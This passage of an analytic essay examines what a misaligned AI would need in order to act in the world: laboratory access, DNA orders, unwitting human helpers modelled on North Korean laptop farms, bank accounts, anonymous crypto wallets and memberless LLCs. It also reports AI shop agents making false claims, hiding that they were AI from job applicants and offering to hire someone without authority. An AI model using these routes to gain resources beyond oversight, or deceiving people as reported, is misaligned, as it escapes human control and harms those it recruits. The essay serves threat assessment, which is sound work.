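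If beginners are too unreliable, an AI might do without them. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had directed experiments in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, an automated facility that takes its instructions from software. The experiments aimed to lower the cost of making a standard test protein with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six months of work and about 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best earlier published result of $698.

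In each round, GPT-5 proposed a set of mixtures, software checked them and turned them into machine instructions, the laboratory ran them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Chose the mixtures, analyzed the results, proposed explanations and suggested new ingredients |
| Machines | Dispensed liquids, moved plates, kept them warm and measured the protein |
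| Staff | Wrote the machines' programs, prepared and loaded supplies, bought ingredients, made the cell extract and fixed problems |
| An outside supplier | Produced DNA in bulk |

Smith and colleagues describe human involvement in the experiments as "primarily limited" to preparing, loading and unloading supplies. That is fair for a single round, but their account of the whole project includes much more. When early results varied too much, staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several of them. Between rounds, they improved the cell extract and switched to a different DNA design. Results then improved sharply, but GPT-5 had also just gained access to the internet and to a rival group's paper on the same problem, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model. The headline price comes from tests in small tubes, which staff ran by hand.

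OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents the project as a way to remove the main bottleneck in much of biology, the slow repetition of experiments. Press accounts were less enthusiastic. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the limitations significant, and Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, credited the scientists and GPT-5 equally. The project's paper has 52 authors, 47 of them at Ginkgo. Some may have contributed only briefly, but the list gives a rough idea of how many specialists were involved in a laboratory that its builders call autonomous.

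Automation saved labor. Smith and colleagues doubt that they could have run so many experiments so quickly without it, and they attribute most of the cost of such a laboratory to supplies rather than staff. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed and the laboratory ran in the main rounds had basic flaws, although software had already rejected designs that broke the rules.

The task suited machines unusually well because it was mostly mixing small, measured amounts of liquid and reading a signal. Much other work in biology is less regular. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of how scientists might use AI in physical work, notes that laboratory robots are still expensive and inflexible, so people in most academic laboratories do such tasks by hand. An AI that wanted to automate a new kind of experiment would first need specialists to set up the machines.

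### Buying laboratory work and DNA

An AI could buy what it needs from companies instead of building it. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, the AI does this by mail order. The companies' staff would then be its helpers, and they would be skilled, already equipped and probably unaware of the plan.

Customers of a remote-controlled laboratory may have to describe their experiments in a fixed digital form. At Ginkgo's laboratory, GPT-5 had to specify each experiment with a set plate layout, standard controls, four copies of every mixture, and amounts within an allowed range. It could use only ingredients that the laboratory had in stock. When it requested others, staff looked for them and added those they could buy. The form kept impossible orders from reaching the machines and limited GPT-5 to a type of experiment that Ginkgo's staff had already planned.

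GPT-5 did not need to open an account, because OpenAI and Ginkgo were partners and their employees had arranged everything. A company that takes outside orders would presumably want a customer it could bill and hold to a contract. An AI would need a person or a firm to act as that customer, as it would to open a bank account.

Orders for synthetic DNA may face a stricter check. Companies that make DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the buyer is. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes such screening as one layer of defense, alongside control over sensitive information, early detection of misuse, and a fast response that also identifies the attacker. She assumes that people will find ways around any single measure.

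In the United States, the main proposal to make screening compulsory is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write the rules. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on January 29, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. According to PolicyRisk's tracker page, DNA suppliers would have to screen orders, verify their customers' identity and undergo audits, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations. An opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute says that the rules would cover every supplier selling to American customers, and that a second bill would have the government's standards institute develop technical standards. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has endorsed the Cotton bill as a way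 to reduce risk in the near term.

The mandate was still only a proposal on May 10, when PolicyRisk listed the bill as "introduced". If it became law, a hostile AI would have more trouble with the identity check than with the form. It would have to order under a real customer's name, and investigators would visit that customer if something went wrong.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo offers the closest thing to a historical tally of what a biological weapons program needs. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its program the most extensive known attempt by anyone outside a government. The cult did not lack people or money. By the usual estimates, it had about 10,000 followers in Japan by the mid-1990s and more in Russia, and its wealth was between hundreds of millions of dollars and a billion. It put only a small part of either into biology, but its leaders could have spent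 more if money had been the obstacle.

Aum Shinrikyo also had several years. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* recounts that the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with a bacterial toxin. It released large amounts near government buildings and American bases, but the product was harmless and nobody noticed. By 1992 it had turned to anthrax. A release over a Tokyo neighborhood in 1993 left a bad smell and some dead animals but injured no people.

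Aum Shinrikyo's work with chemical weapons had a different result. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the difficulties the cult had in making its weapons, drawing on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the study. When he presented the first edition, he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had graduate training, but the cult lacked experience with the particular organisms it was trying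 to grow.

That supports the view that tacit knowledge is a barrier, though the evidence comes from one strange group. Aum also had no AI to consult. With a good model, Endo's team might have learned what it was doing wrong, or at least that its product did not work. Bleek points out that the cult kept trying after it failed. It then did the most harm in a field that suited its skills better. A hostile AI might be just as persistent and as willing to change its plans.

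The only other comparable case Bleek counts is the anthrax letters mailed to American journalists and politicians in 2001. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one insider with years of practice and a working laboratory did what a rich organization could not.

### Expertise or hands

Many researchers and policymakers see lack of expertise as the main barrier and worry that AI will remove it by giving beginners the guidance they need. The trial offers some support for this view. The DNA task went badly in large part because the models gave wrong answers, and newer models give better ones. Jia and colleagues doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier. They argue that the simplest kind of misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that a dangerous outcome may not require some of the judgment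 that takes experts years to acquire. Planners had expected growing cells to depend heavily on practice with a mentor, yet more than half the people without AI managed it.

The opposing view is that information was never the main obstacle. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long path. Someone still has to obtain materials, build and test the result, and have a reason to continue, and each stage can fail. The trial supports this view too, because about 95% of the AI users did not finish the core tasks even though they were given the room, equipment and materials.

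Newer models give better advice, so it is more plausible than it was in 2025 that AI can substitute for expertise, at least in work that can be done on a computer. The better advice is much weaker evidence about whether a beginner could complete the laboratory work, because an AI can correct only the mistakes that the beginner shows or describes to it. A trial with current models and participants who photograph every step would be better evidence on this question than another benchmark. Neither such a trial nor the Ginkgo project would show how an AI could get access to a laboratory.

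A hostile AI would have little reason to insist on beginners. There are many biology graduates, so it could try to hire someone with several years of laboratory experience, who might replace dozens of novices. But a trained biologist is also much more likely to understand what the work is for. It would be easier to hide this from beginners, but on the trial's figures the AI would need many of them, for months, in a place where nobody asked questions. A specialist who already has a job has access to a laboratory, but it belongs to an employer, and colleagues there may ask about the work.

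## Identities and bank accounts lent to North Korea's remote workers

Some of the helpers a hostile AI would look for need only a name, a home address and a bank account. North Korea has spent years obtaining these from people in the United States. Its remote IT workers are trained programmers, many of them living in North Korea, China or Russia, who take jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. Their government reportedly keeps most of the pay. Sanctions bar American companies from hiring them, so they cannot apply under their own names. Like an AI agent, they can do the work remotely but cannot come to the office, sign for a parcel or open an American bank account themselves.

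John Eisenberg, who heads the Justice Department's national security division, wrote in a court memo that North Korea's remote-work schemes "would not be successful without U.S.-based facilitators" (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions*). His division prosecutes those facilitators, so he has a reason to stress their importance, but the court cases largely support his claim.

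### Christina Chapman's laptops

During the pandemic, Christina Chapman was living in a trailer in Minnesota without running water and trying to learn to code. In AARP's podcast episode *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*, an FBI agent says Chapman did badly on a coding test for one job, and the same employer then offered her another as the face of its North American branch. The pay let her move to a house outside Phoenix.

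Companies usually send a new remote employee a laptop. Chapman received these laptops at her house and kept them running and online. The workers used them from abroad, while each company believed its employee was in the United States. Investigators call a house like hers a "laptop farm".

The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) gives the final figures. Chapman helped the workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. The workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and earned more than $17 million. Agents seized more than 90 laptops from her house in October 2023, and she had already shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

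She did three things that the workers could not do for themselves. She provided an American address where the companies could send equipment. She kept the machines and labeled each one with the names of the company and the supposed employee. She also received the wages, either paid directly into her bank accounts or as payroll checks that she deposited, and passed the money on overseas.

The workers already had the programming skills and had stolen most of the names they used, so she did not supply these. The 68 people whose names they used were not recruited helpers, since nobody asked them for anything, but the scheme still harmed them. Some received tax bills for wages they had never earned, and one could not get unemployment benefits because somebody was working under that person's Social Security number.

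Chapman also had no position at any of the 309 companies, but with a spare room she helped outsiders gain insider access to them. The companies themselves gave the workers passwords and access to internal systems, as they would any new employee.

### Jobs and dollars per helper

If each company provided one job, Chapman supported at least 309 jobs and $17.1 million in pay over three years. She charged $176,850, according to *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025). That is about 1% of the total pay, or $59,000 a year. At one point she was so busy that she hired two assistants. If they are counted as full helpers, the figures fall to 103 jobs and $5.7 million per person, though the FBI agent says they also cooked and did household chores. Because the jobs were spread over three years, the 90 laptops are a better guide to how many she could look after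 at once.

Other cases look much less efficient. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a network that Kejia Wang managed from New Jersey between about 2021 and October 2024. He and five other Americans housed hundreds of computers and received nearly $700,000. The remote workers used more than 80 stolen identities, got jobs at more than 100 companies and earned over $5 million. In April 2026, Wang was sentenced to nine years in prison and his friend Zhenxing Wang to more than seven and a half.

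Two smaller operators, Matthew Knoot in Nashville and Erick Prince in New York, each received 18-month prison sentences in May 2026. Knoot housed laptops for 13 months for workers at four companies. Prince used his firm to supply supposedly certified workers. Prosecutors charged him alongside two North Koreans and two alleged accomplices, one American and one Mexican. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, the North Koreans paid Knoot $15,100 and Prince $89,000.

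The most recent case is an indictment in Ohio, announced on October 13, 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that prosecutors accuse two Americans of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026. Prosecutors describe a third American as central to the scheme but have not charged him. No court has yet tested these claims.

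| Case | Known helpers | Companies per helper | Pay per helper | Helpers' share of the pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 1, or 3 with her assistants | 309, or 103 | $17.1 million, or $5.7 million | 1% |
| Wang network | 6 | About 17 | About $830,000 | 14% |
| Prince | 3, two of them not yet tried | About 21 | About $310,000 | 9% for Prince alone |
| Knoot | 1 | 4 | About $250,000 | 6% |
| Ohio indictment | 3, none yet tried | About 23 | About $1 million | Not known |

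Chapman's case is one of the largest the Justice Department has brought, so the other cases in the table are probably more typical. Raids also suggest that most operations are smaller than hers. In September 2026, agents visited more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices, an average of fewer than five per address (Justice Department, 2026). The totals can grow as investigators learn more. When prosecutors first charged Chapman, the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024) put the workers' earnings at $6.8 million or more, well under half the final figure.

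Some helpers organize others. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website that rented and sold identities and accounts to overseas workers. He managed as many as 871 identities and paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to keep computers in their homes, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme That Generated Income*. His clients got jobs at 40 companies. When one client was unhappy with the laptop farm in Virginia, Didenko was told to send the computer to Chapman's instead. A worker who lost one helper could evidently find another, at least while Didenko and Chapman were both operating.

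### The size of the whole scheme

SecurityWeek estimates that roughly 3,000 workers abroad and another 1,000 inside North Korea together bring in between $250 million and $600 million a year. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives a higher figure, nearly $800 million for 2024. That would average about $200,000 for each of the 4,000 workers, which is possible because some hold several jobs at once, but most of them would have to earn a lot.

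Nobody has published a count of the helpers. When The Record reported Chapman's sentence, it noted that neither the police nor security companies had estimated the number of laptop farms. The court cases allow a rough guess. Chapman's farm brought in about $5.7 million a year, and at that rate it would take 44 to 105 people like her to bring in the $250 million to $600 million a year. The Wang network brought in only about $240,000 a year per helper, and at that rate it would take 1,000 to 2,500 people.

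The small laptop farms in Texas suggest the higher range. But many of the workers take freelance jobs that involve no company laptop, and others work for companies outside the United States. Even 2,500 helpers would be fewer than the workers they served, and most of the helpers would not know of one another.

### What the helpers knew

Chapman may have thought at first that the job was legitimate, but she seems to have become a knowing accomplice to fraud. She later wrote in a message that she could go to federal prison for it, and she carried on. The FBI agent's impression is that she looked the other way because she liked the steady paycheck. She believed that the workers were in China or came from there, and told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved. When agents searched her house, they told her to keep her messages, but her contact advised her to delete them, and she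 tried to.

That fits the willful ignorance Krook describes. Chapman knew her own part was illegal and did not ask whom it served, which was enough for the workers. A hostile AI might likewise need only helpers who could tolerate a fraud, and they are probably much easier to find than people who would knowingly help an AI take control.

Others knew more. Kejia Wang traveled to China to discuss the scheme with people there, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. Didenko admitted in messages that he thought he was helping North Koreans. The Americans convicted by April 2026 also included an active-duty soldier and a nail technician.

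Some helpers are hard to classify. In 2024 Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security firm DTEX, and his colleagues set up a front company to attract North Korean applicants. Gerut recounts that they asked one candidate to come in person, expecting him to give up. A young man arrived with a genuine identity card in the candidate's name, but he was not the person they had seen on video. Another man, in Minnesota, then accepted delivery of the work laptop. Both men later denied any part in the scheme, and the first said thieves had used his identity for ten jobs since 2021. As far as Barnhart knew, the police had taken no action against either man.

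In early 2026 both names appeared again, on the board of an American staffing company that investigators consider a North Korean front. The two men may not have known. Someone who lends an identity once can therefore keep helping a scheme for years after leaving it, so it is hard to count a scheme's helpers at any given time.

### How the cases came to light

The FBI learned of Chapman's laptop farm through one company, which had noticed that an employee's addresses did not match and then found two online profiles for the same person. From shipping records, the FBI then learned that many companies were sending equipment to one house. Agents also found a video Chapman had posted in which she talked about her breakfast, with shelves of open laptops behind her.

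After the press reported the charges, other companies recognized the pattern among their own staff and called the FBI. People who had agreed to keep laptops at home also called, because they now suspected that they were part of a fraud. If a hostile AI relied on many similar helpers, publicity about one could likewise lead others to contact the authorities.

Discovery was slow, however. Knoot lasted about a year, Chapman three and Prince four, and the Ohio indictment covers seven. People whose names the workers stole may not find out until a tax bill arrives a year or two later. These cases do not show how long an average helper lasts, because they include only those the police solved, and nobody knows how many helpers stopped unnoticed.

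Prosecutors have brought the helpers to court far more often than the workers, because the helpers lived where American police could arrest them. Eight other people charged in the Wang case remained at large in April 2026, and the State Department was offering up to $5 million for information.

### Where money needs a name

Employers do not usually pay someone who has no bank account. A bank's identity check normally requires a name, a date of birth, an address and an official number or document. The account then belongs to the person who passed the check, even if someone else is giving the instructions.

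A company can hold the account instead, but a bank generally asks which people own and control the company. Whether software could own a company is a separate legal question. The Wangs set up companies with no employees or business and opened accounts for them, and employers paid millions of dollars into those accounts. Lyngaas (2026), in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*, quotes Barnhart explaining that an American person, an American address and a front company together made the workers look like a domestic business.

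A third check comes when someone converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Exchanges that do this for the public must verify their customers in most large economies, and they have to pay the money into an account that someone has already opened.

A money mule is a person who receives money for someone else and passes it on. Chapman did this along with her other duties. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published by the FBI's internet crime center, explains that workers often give an employer a third party's bank account and let that person keep part of the payment as a fee. The Treasury Department has sanctioned the head of a Vietnamese company who, it says, converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans in two years. It has also sanctioned a man who probably let a North Korean use his identity to open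 bank accounts.

These checks ensure that some identified person is connected with the money. They are much less effective at ensuring that this person controls it.

### Cryptocurrency without a name

A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a pair of long numbers, one public and one secret. Software can generate the pair in a moment without any company's approval. Anyone who has the secret number can spend what the wallet holds. An AI agent could therefore hold cryptocurrency and pay anyone willing to accept it, without needing a legal identity, a bank or a helper.

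Paying in cryptocurrency requires a recipient willing to take it, though. Most landlords, electricity companies and equipment suppliers expect ordinary money from a customer they can identify. Many individuals cannot easily accept cryptocurrency either, as RentAHuman's first weeks showed.

Companies can also freeze some of the money. Many people who pay in cryptocurrency use stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. Tether and Circle, the largest issuers, can block the tokens in a particular wallet. The GENIUS Act, an American law of July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to do so when a court or agency lawfully orders it. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this, but an exchange can freeze bitcoin that a customer keeps there. It can also refuse coins that it traces to a crime, because the record of transfers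 is public. The authorities seized about $181,000 in dollars and cryptocurrency from Didenko and his accomplices.

### Payment systems for AI agents

In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a system that lets an AI agent shop for a customer. The agent pays with a credential linked to the customer's card, within limits the customer has approved. In September 2025, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a digital "mandate" stating what the agent may buy. The mandate gives the seller evidence that a person authorized the purchase. If the payment is by card, a bank has already checked that person's identity and knows where to send the bill.

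In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, released x402, a standard that lets AI agents pay websites without opening accounts with them. A website replies to an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays from a wallet, typically in stablecoins. The standard itself does not require anyone's name. In February 2026 Coinbase added wallets designed for agents, with spending limits.

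A wallet can usually still be linked to a person, because somebody bought the tokens at an exchange that checks its customers' identities. An agent that earned its own tokens would weaken this link. It could then buy data, software and computing time from sellers that accept such payments, which may be the largest change since North Korea's workers began. The new payment systems are less useful to an agent that needs a salary from an ordinary employer, which will still ask who is being paid.

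### How far the comparison holds

The North Korean workers are people backed by a state. The state trains them for years, and it has specialists for writing résumés, attending interviews and doing the job, as Evan Gordenker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told diplomats in January 2026. According to Fortune, many of the workers live in groups of four or five in China or Russia. They also have accomplices in Vietnam, Laos and Spain. If an American helper goes to prison, the organization survives and can recruit another. A misaligned AI would have to do all this work itself or get people to do it.

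A misaligned AI might be able to do much of this work itself. The North Korean workers already use AI to create false personas and, in one case that Gordenker's team observed, to change an accent during a live interview. They also pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for jobs and complete assignments. A sufficiently capable AI could do that work without sleep or wages. It also would not have to send money to a distant government, so it might be able to leave its income in one American account. An AI would therefore need fewer people than North Korea does to do the work and move the money.

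A misaligned AI would still need people for tasks that must be done in person, and the list of those tasks is growing. Greig reports that the FBI's July 2026 alert includes appearing on camera, sitting in meetings, giving fingerprints, and providing urine for drug tests. The alert urges companies that run online job platforms to require in-person interviews. One person who can look after 90 laptops cannot plausibly attend interviews as 90 different employees. If employers follow this advice, the number of helpers needed for each job will rise toward one, whether the applicant is a North Korean or an AI.

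An AI might also be caught sooner. American police cannot arrest a programmer in Pyongyang, but the company whose computers run an AI can read its records and shut it down. Copies of one model may write and behave alike, so a company that recognized one could find the rest. Investigators have linked North Korean applicants through phrases that recur in their résumés. An AI that had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control would be harder to stop.

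Money is less of an obstacle. Chapman's laptop farm alone took in about $5.7 million a year, enough to pay for many errands. But an AI that relied on one such helper would have its income, equipment and links to hundreds of employers in a single house, and the FBI closed Chapman's farm with one search.

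## Companies, contracts and shops run by AI agents

A company would give a hostile AI a more durable base than Chapman's house, because a company can own property, employ people and keep operating when any one of them leaves. Discussions of AI-run companies often treat three legal questions as one: whether software can form a contract, whether it can be a party to one, and whether it can control a company. American law allows software to form contracts but does not recognize it as a party. Scholars disagree about how far it could control a company.

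### Contracts that nobody reads

Most online shops already sell goods without any employee reading the order. Such sales can be binding under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Every state has adopted it except New York, which has its own statute. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or saw the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as a customer who clicks a button knowing that the software will then complete the sale.

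The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", who can be a human being or a company. The 1999 act's drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool in their official comments and hold its user responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt the definition.

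A Canadian case shows how a court may respond when a company denies responsibility for its software. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay.

These rules would help a misaligned AI that still had a user. It could order servers or hire a contractor through the user's accounts, and the supplier would often have a valid claim against the user, even if the user had not seen the order. The user could argue that the AI had exceeded its instructions, but courts have decided few such cases. An AI that nobody was running would have no user to bind to a contract, but it could still buy things by paying in advance, because a seller who already has the money has little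 need to sue. If the seller kept the money and sent nothing, the AI could not go to court.

### Legal personhood

A legal person can own property, owe debts, sue and be sued. Companies have this status as well as humans, and legislatures could in principle extend it to software. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an "electronic person" status for the most advanced robots, but the Commission did not propose one.

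Several American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho denied AI personhood in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing personhood for AI. All three laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so lawmakers were thinking both about AI and about campaigns for the rights of rivers.

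Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property, and prevent them from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. The bill lapses when the two-year session ends at the close of 2026, unless both chambers pass it first.

The ban on AI managers matters most. A law that only denies AI legal personhood leaves an obvious way around it, because a company is already a legal person. If software could direct a company, it could use the company's property and contracts without having any legal status itself.

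### Shawn Bayern's company with no members

Business corporations are a poor fit for this plan because Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a human being. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because its owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like in a contract called an operating agreement.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, used that flexibility in a 2014 essay, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. His argument has four steps:

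1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement for the company.
3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides, within any limits the founder sets.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members and the agreement still in force.

The company would remain a legal person that could own a bank balance or sign a lease, and the software's decisions would count as the company's. Bayern claims that existing law already gives the software most of the practical benefits of legal personhood. He does not claim that the software itself becomes a person.

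The obvious difficulty is that an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form. Bayern points out that this rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change. The founder could therefore write an agreement that lets the company continue. The argument is weaker in states whose statutes are worded differently. Delaware's, for example, dissolves an LLC that has no members unless somebody arranges for a new member to join.

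Bayern's alternative for states that require an LLC to have a member is for two LLCs to each become the other's only member, with the same software directing both. Neither company then has a human member.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, extended the idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He argued that software could lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company in most countries, and that a company can quickly move to another jurisdiction if its current one becomes hostile. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones had no human controller. They also compete for registration fees, which makes a ban hard to enforce. LoPucki was particularly worried about crime. Software that controlled a company could trade and accumulate money under the company's identity while hiding that it was software, and the threat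 of prison would not deter it.

Later events partly support this. Since 2021, Wyoming has let decentralized autonomous organizations, groups whose rules run partly as software on a blockchain, register as LLCs. In March 2025 the Treasury Department dropped a requirement that American companies report their real owners to the federal government. But banks still ask who owns a company, so it would have to name someone to open an account.

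### Would a court accept it?

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, rejects Bayern's reading. Courts read a statute as a whole and in light of its purpose, and legislatures wrote LLC laws for people who own businesses. A judge could therefore decide that lawmakers never meant to allow a company that nobody owns. The judge could also ask how an agreement stays in force after its only human party has left.

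Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). He thinks critics assume that judges will find a way to avoid results that seem strange to them, and he doubts that courts treat business law this way. Courts routinely enforce unusual agreements when the statute permits them. Foundations and trusts also follow a founder's instructions long after the founder has died, though they have human trustees or directors.

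No court is known to have ruled on a memberless LLC. Scherer is probably right that a judge would resist the arrangement if the company had done serious harm. But a company can operate for years before anyone challenges it, and a supplier whose bills are paid has no reason to ask whether the company has members. The model act may make a challenge harder, because it lets a member ask a court to dissolve a company whose business is unlawful, and a memberless LLC has no member to do so.

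A more practical obstacle is that a company needs people in certain roles. Most states require an LLC to name a registered agent, a person or firm with a local address that accepts legal papers. The IRS expects a company to name a responsible individual when it applies for a tax number. A company generally has to appear in court through a licensed lawyer. Many states can dissolve a company that stops filing reports or fails to replace a registered agent who has quit.

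A memberless company could hire most of these people as an ordinary company does, without giving any of them the right to overrule the software. They could still refuse to work for it, and a lawyer would want to know who was giving the instructions. Bayern's arrangement leaves no owner who could overrule the software, but it still needs a founder to start the company and then give it up.

A misaligned AI might not need the arrangement, because a passive owner who approved everything would leave it with nearly as much control, and the company would look normal to a bank. The owner could stop approving its decisions, but might not notice a reason to.

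### Project Vend

In three recent trials, AI agents ran small businesses under ordinary law, while people did the physical work and anything that required a legal identity. The earliest was Project Vend, which Anthropic began in its San Francisco office in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. "Claudius", an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic staff.

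Andon Labs' employees stocked the shelves and, according to Anthropic, also acted as the wholesaler without making this clear to Claudius. The agent's email tool could not send real emails. The trial therefore tested Claudius's judgment more than its ability to find suppliers and persuade them to sell to it.

Its judgment was poor, and the shop lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed to have attended a contract signing in person, at the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*.

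Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models and better tools and added vending machines in New York and London. The business lost money in far fewer weeks. Claudius could research suppliers in a web browser but had no way to pay them, a restriction meant to make it check with a person before every purchase. Staff in each city stocked the machines.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, "Seymour Cash", to stop it from giving too much away, but Cash was a weak substitute for human supervision. Discounts fell by about 80%, yet Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses.

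The legal mistakes are more relevant to a company without people. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When an employee later reported shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire that person as its security officer. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases, staff intervened before the agents had committed the business to anything.

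Those employees knew they were dealing with an experiment, and many enjoyed trying to trick it. Outsiders did more damage when Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A business that needs income would have to withstand this kind of manipulation from customers.

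### Andon Labs' shop

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in the Cow Hollow district of San Francisco. Its manager is "Luna", an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna started with a budget of $100,000, a company payment card, an internet connection and instructions to set up a profitable shop. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and takes customers' orders by phone.

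Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that Andon Labs' two founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed the shop's lease. The lease runs for three years at $7,500 a month, and the company also obtained the permits, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

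Luna hired people for much of the physical preparation. It found painters through Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. To advertise for permanent staff, it had to show that the business was genuine, and according to RetailWire it used the company's articles of incorporation, its founding document. It then held video interviews of five to 15 minutes and offered jobs to about half the applicants. Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI. When one remarked that Luna's camera was off, it replied that it had no face.

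That is stronger evidence that an AI can recruit people for ongoing work than RentAHuman offers. But the workers' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Applicants might have been more cautious about a job with an employer they could not identify.

#### Luna as a boss

Luna's main staffing problem was an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but it did not enforce the attendance policy it had written because it had lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up its rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

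The employee had also worked out how little Luna could do from a distance. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to stop because nobody else was in the shop. Afterwards, Luna recommended a replacement who had missed an interview. A hostile AI with its own staff would face the same problems, and might have no human colleagues to remind it of its rules.

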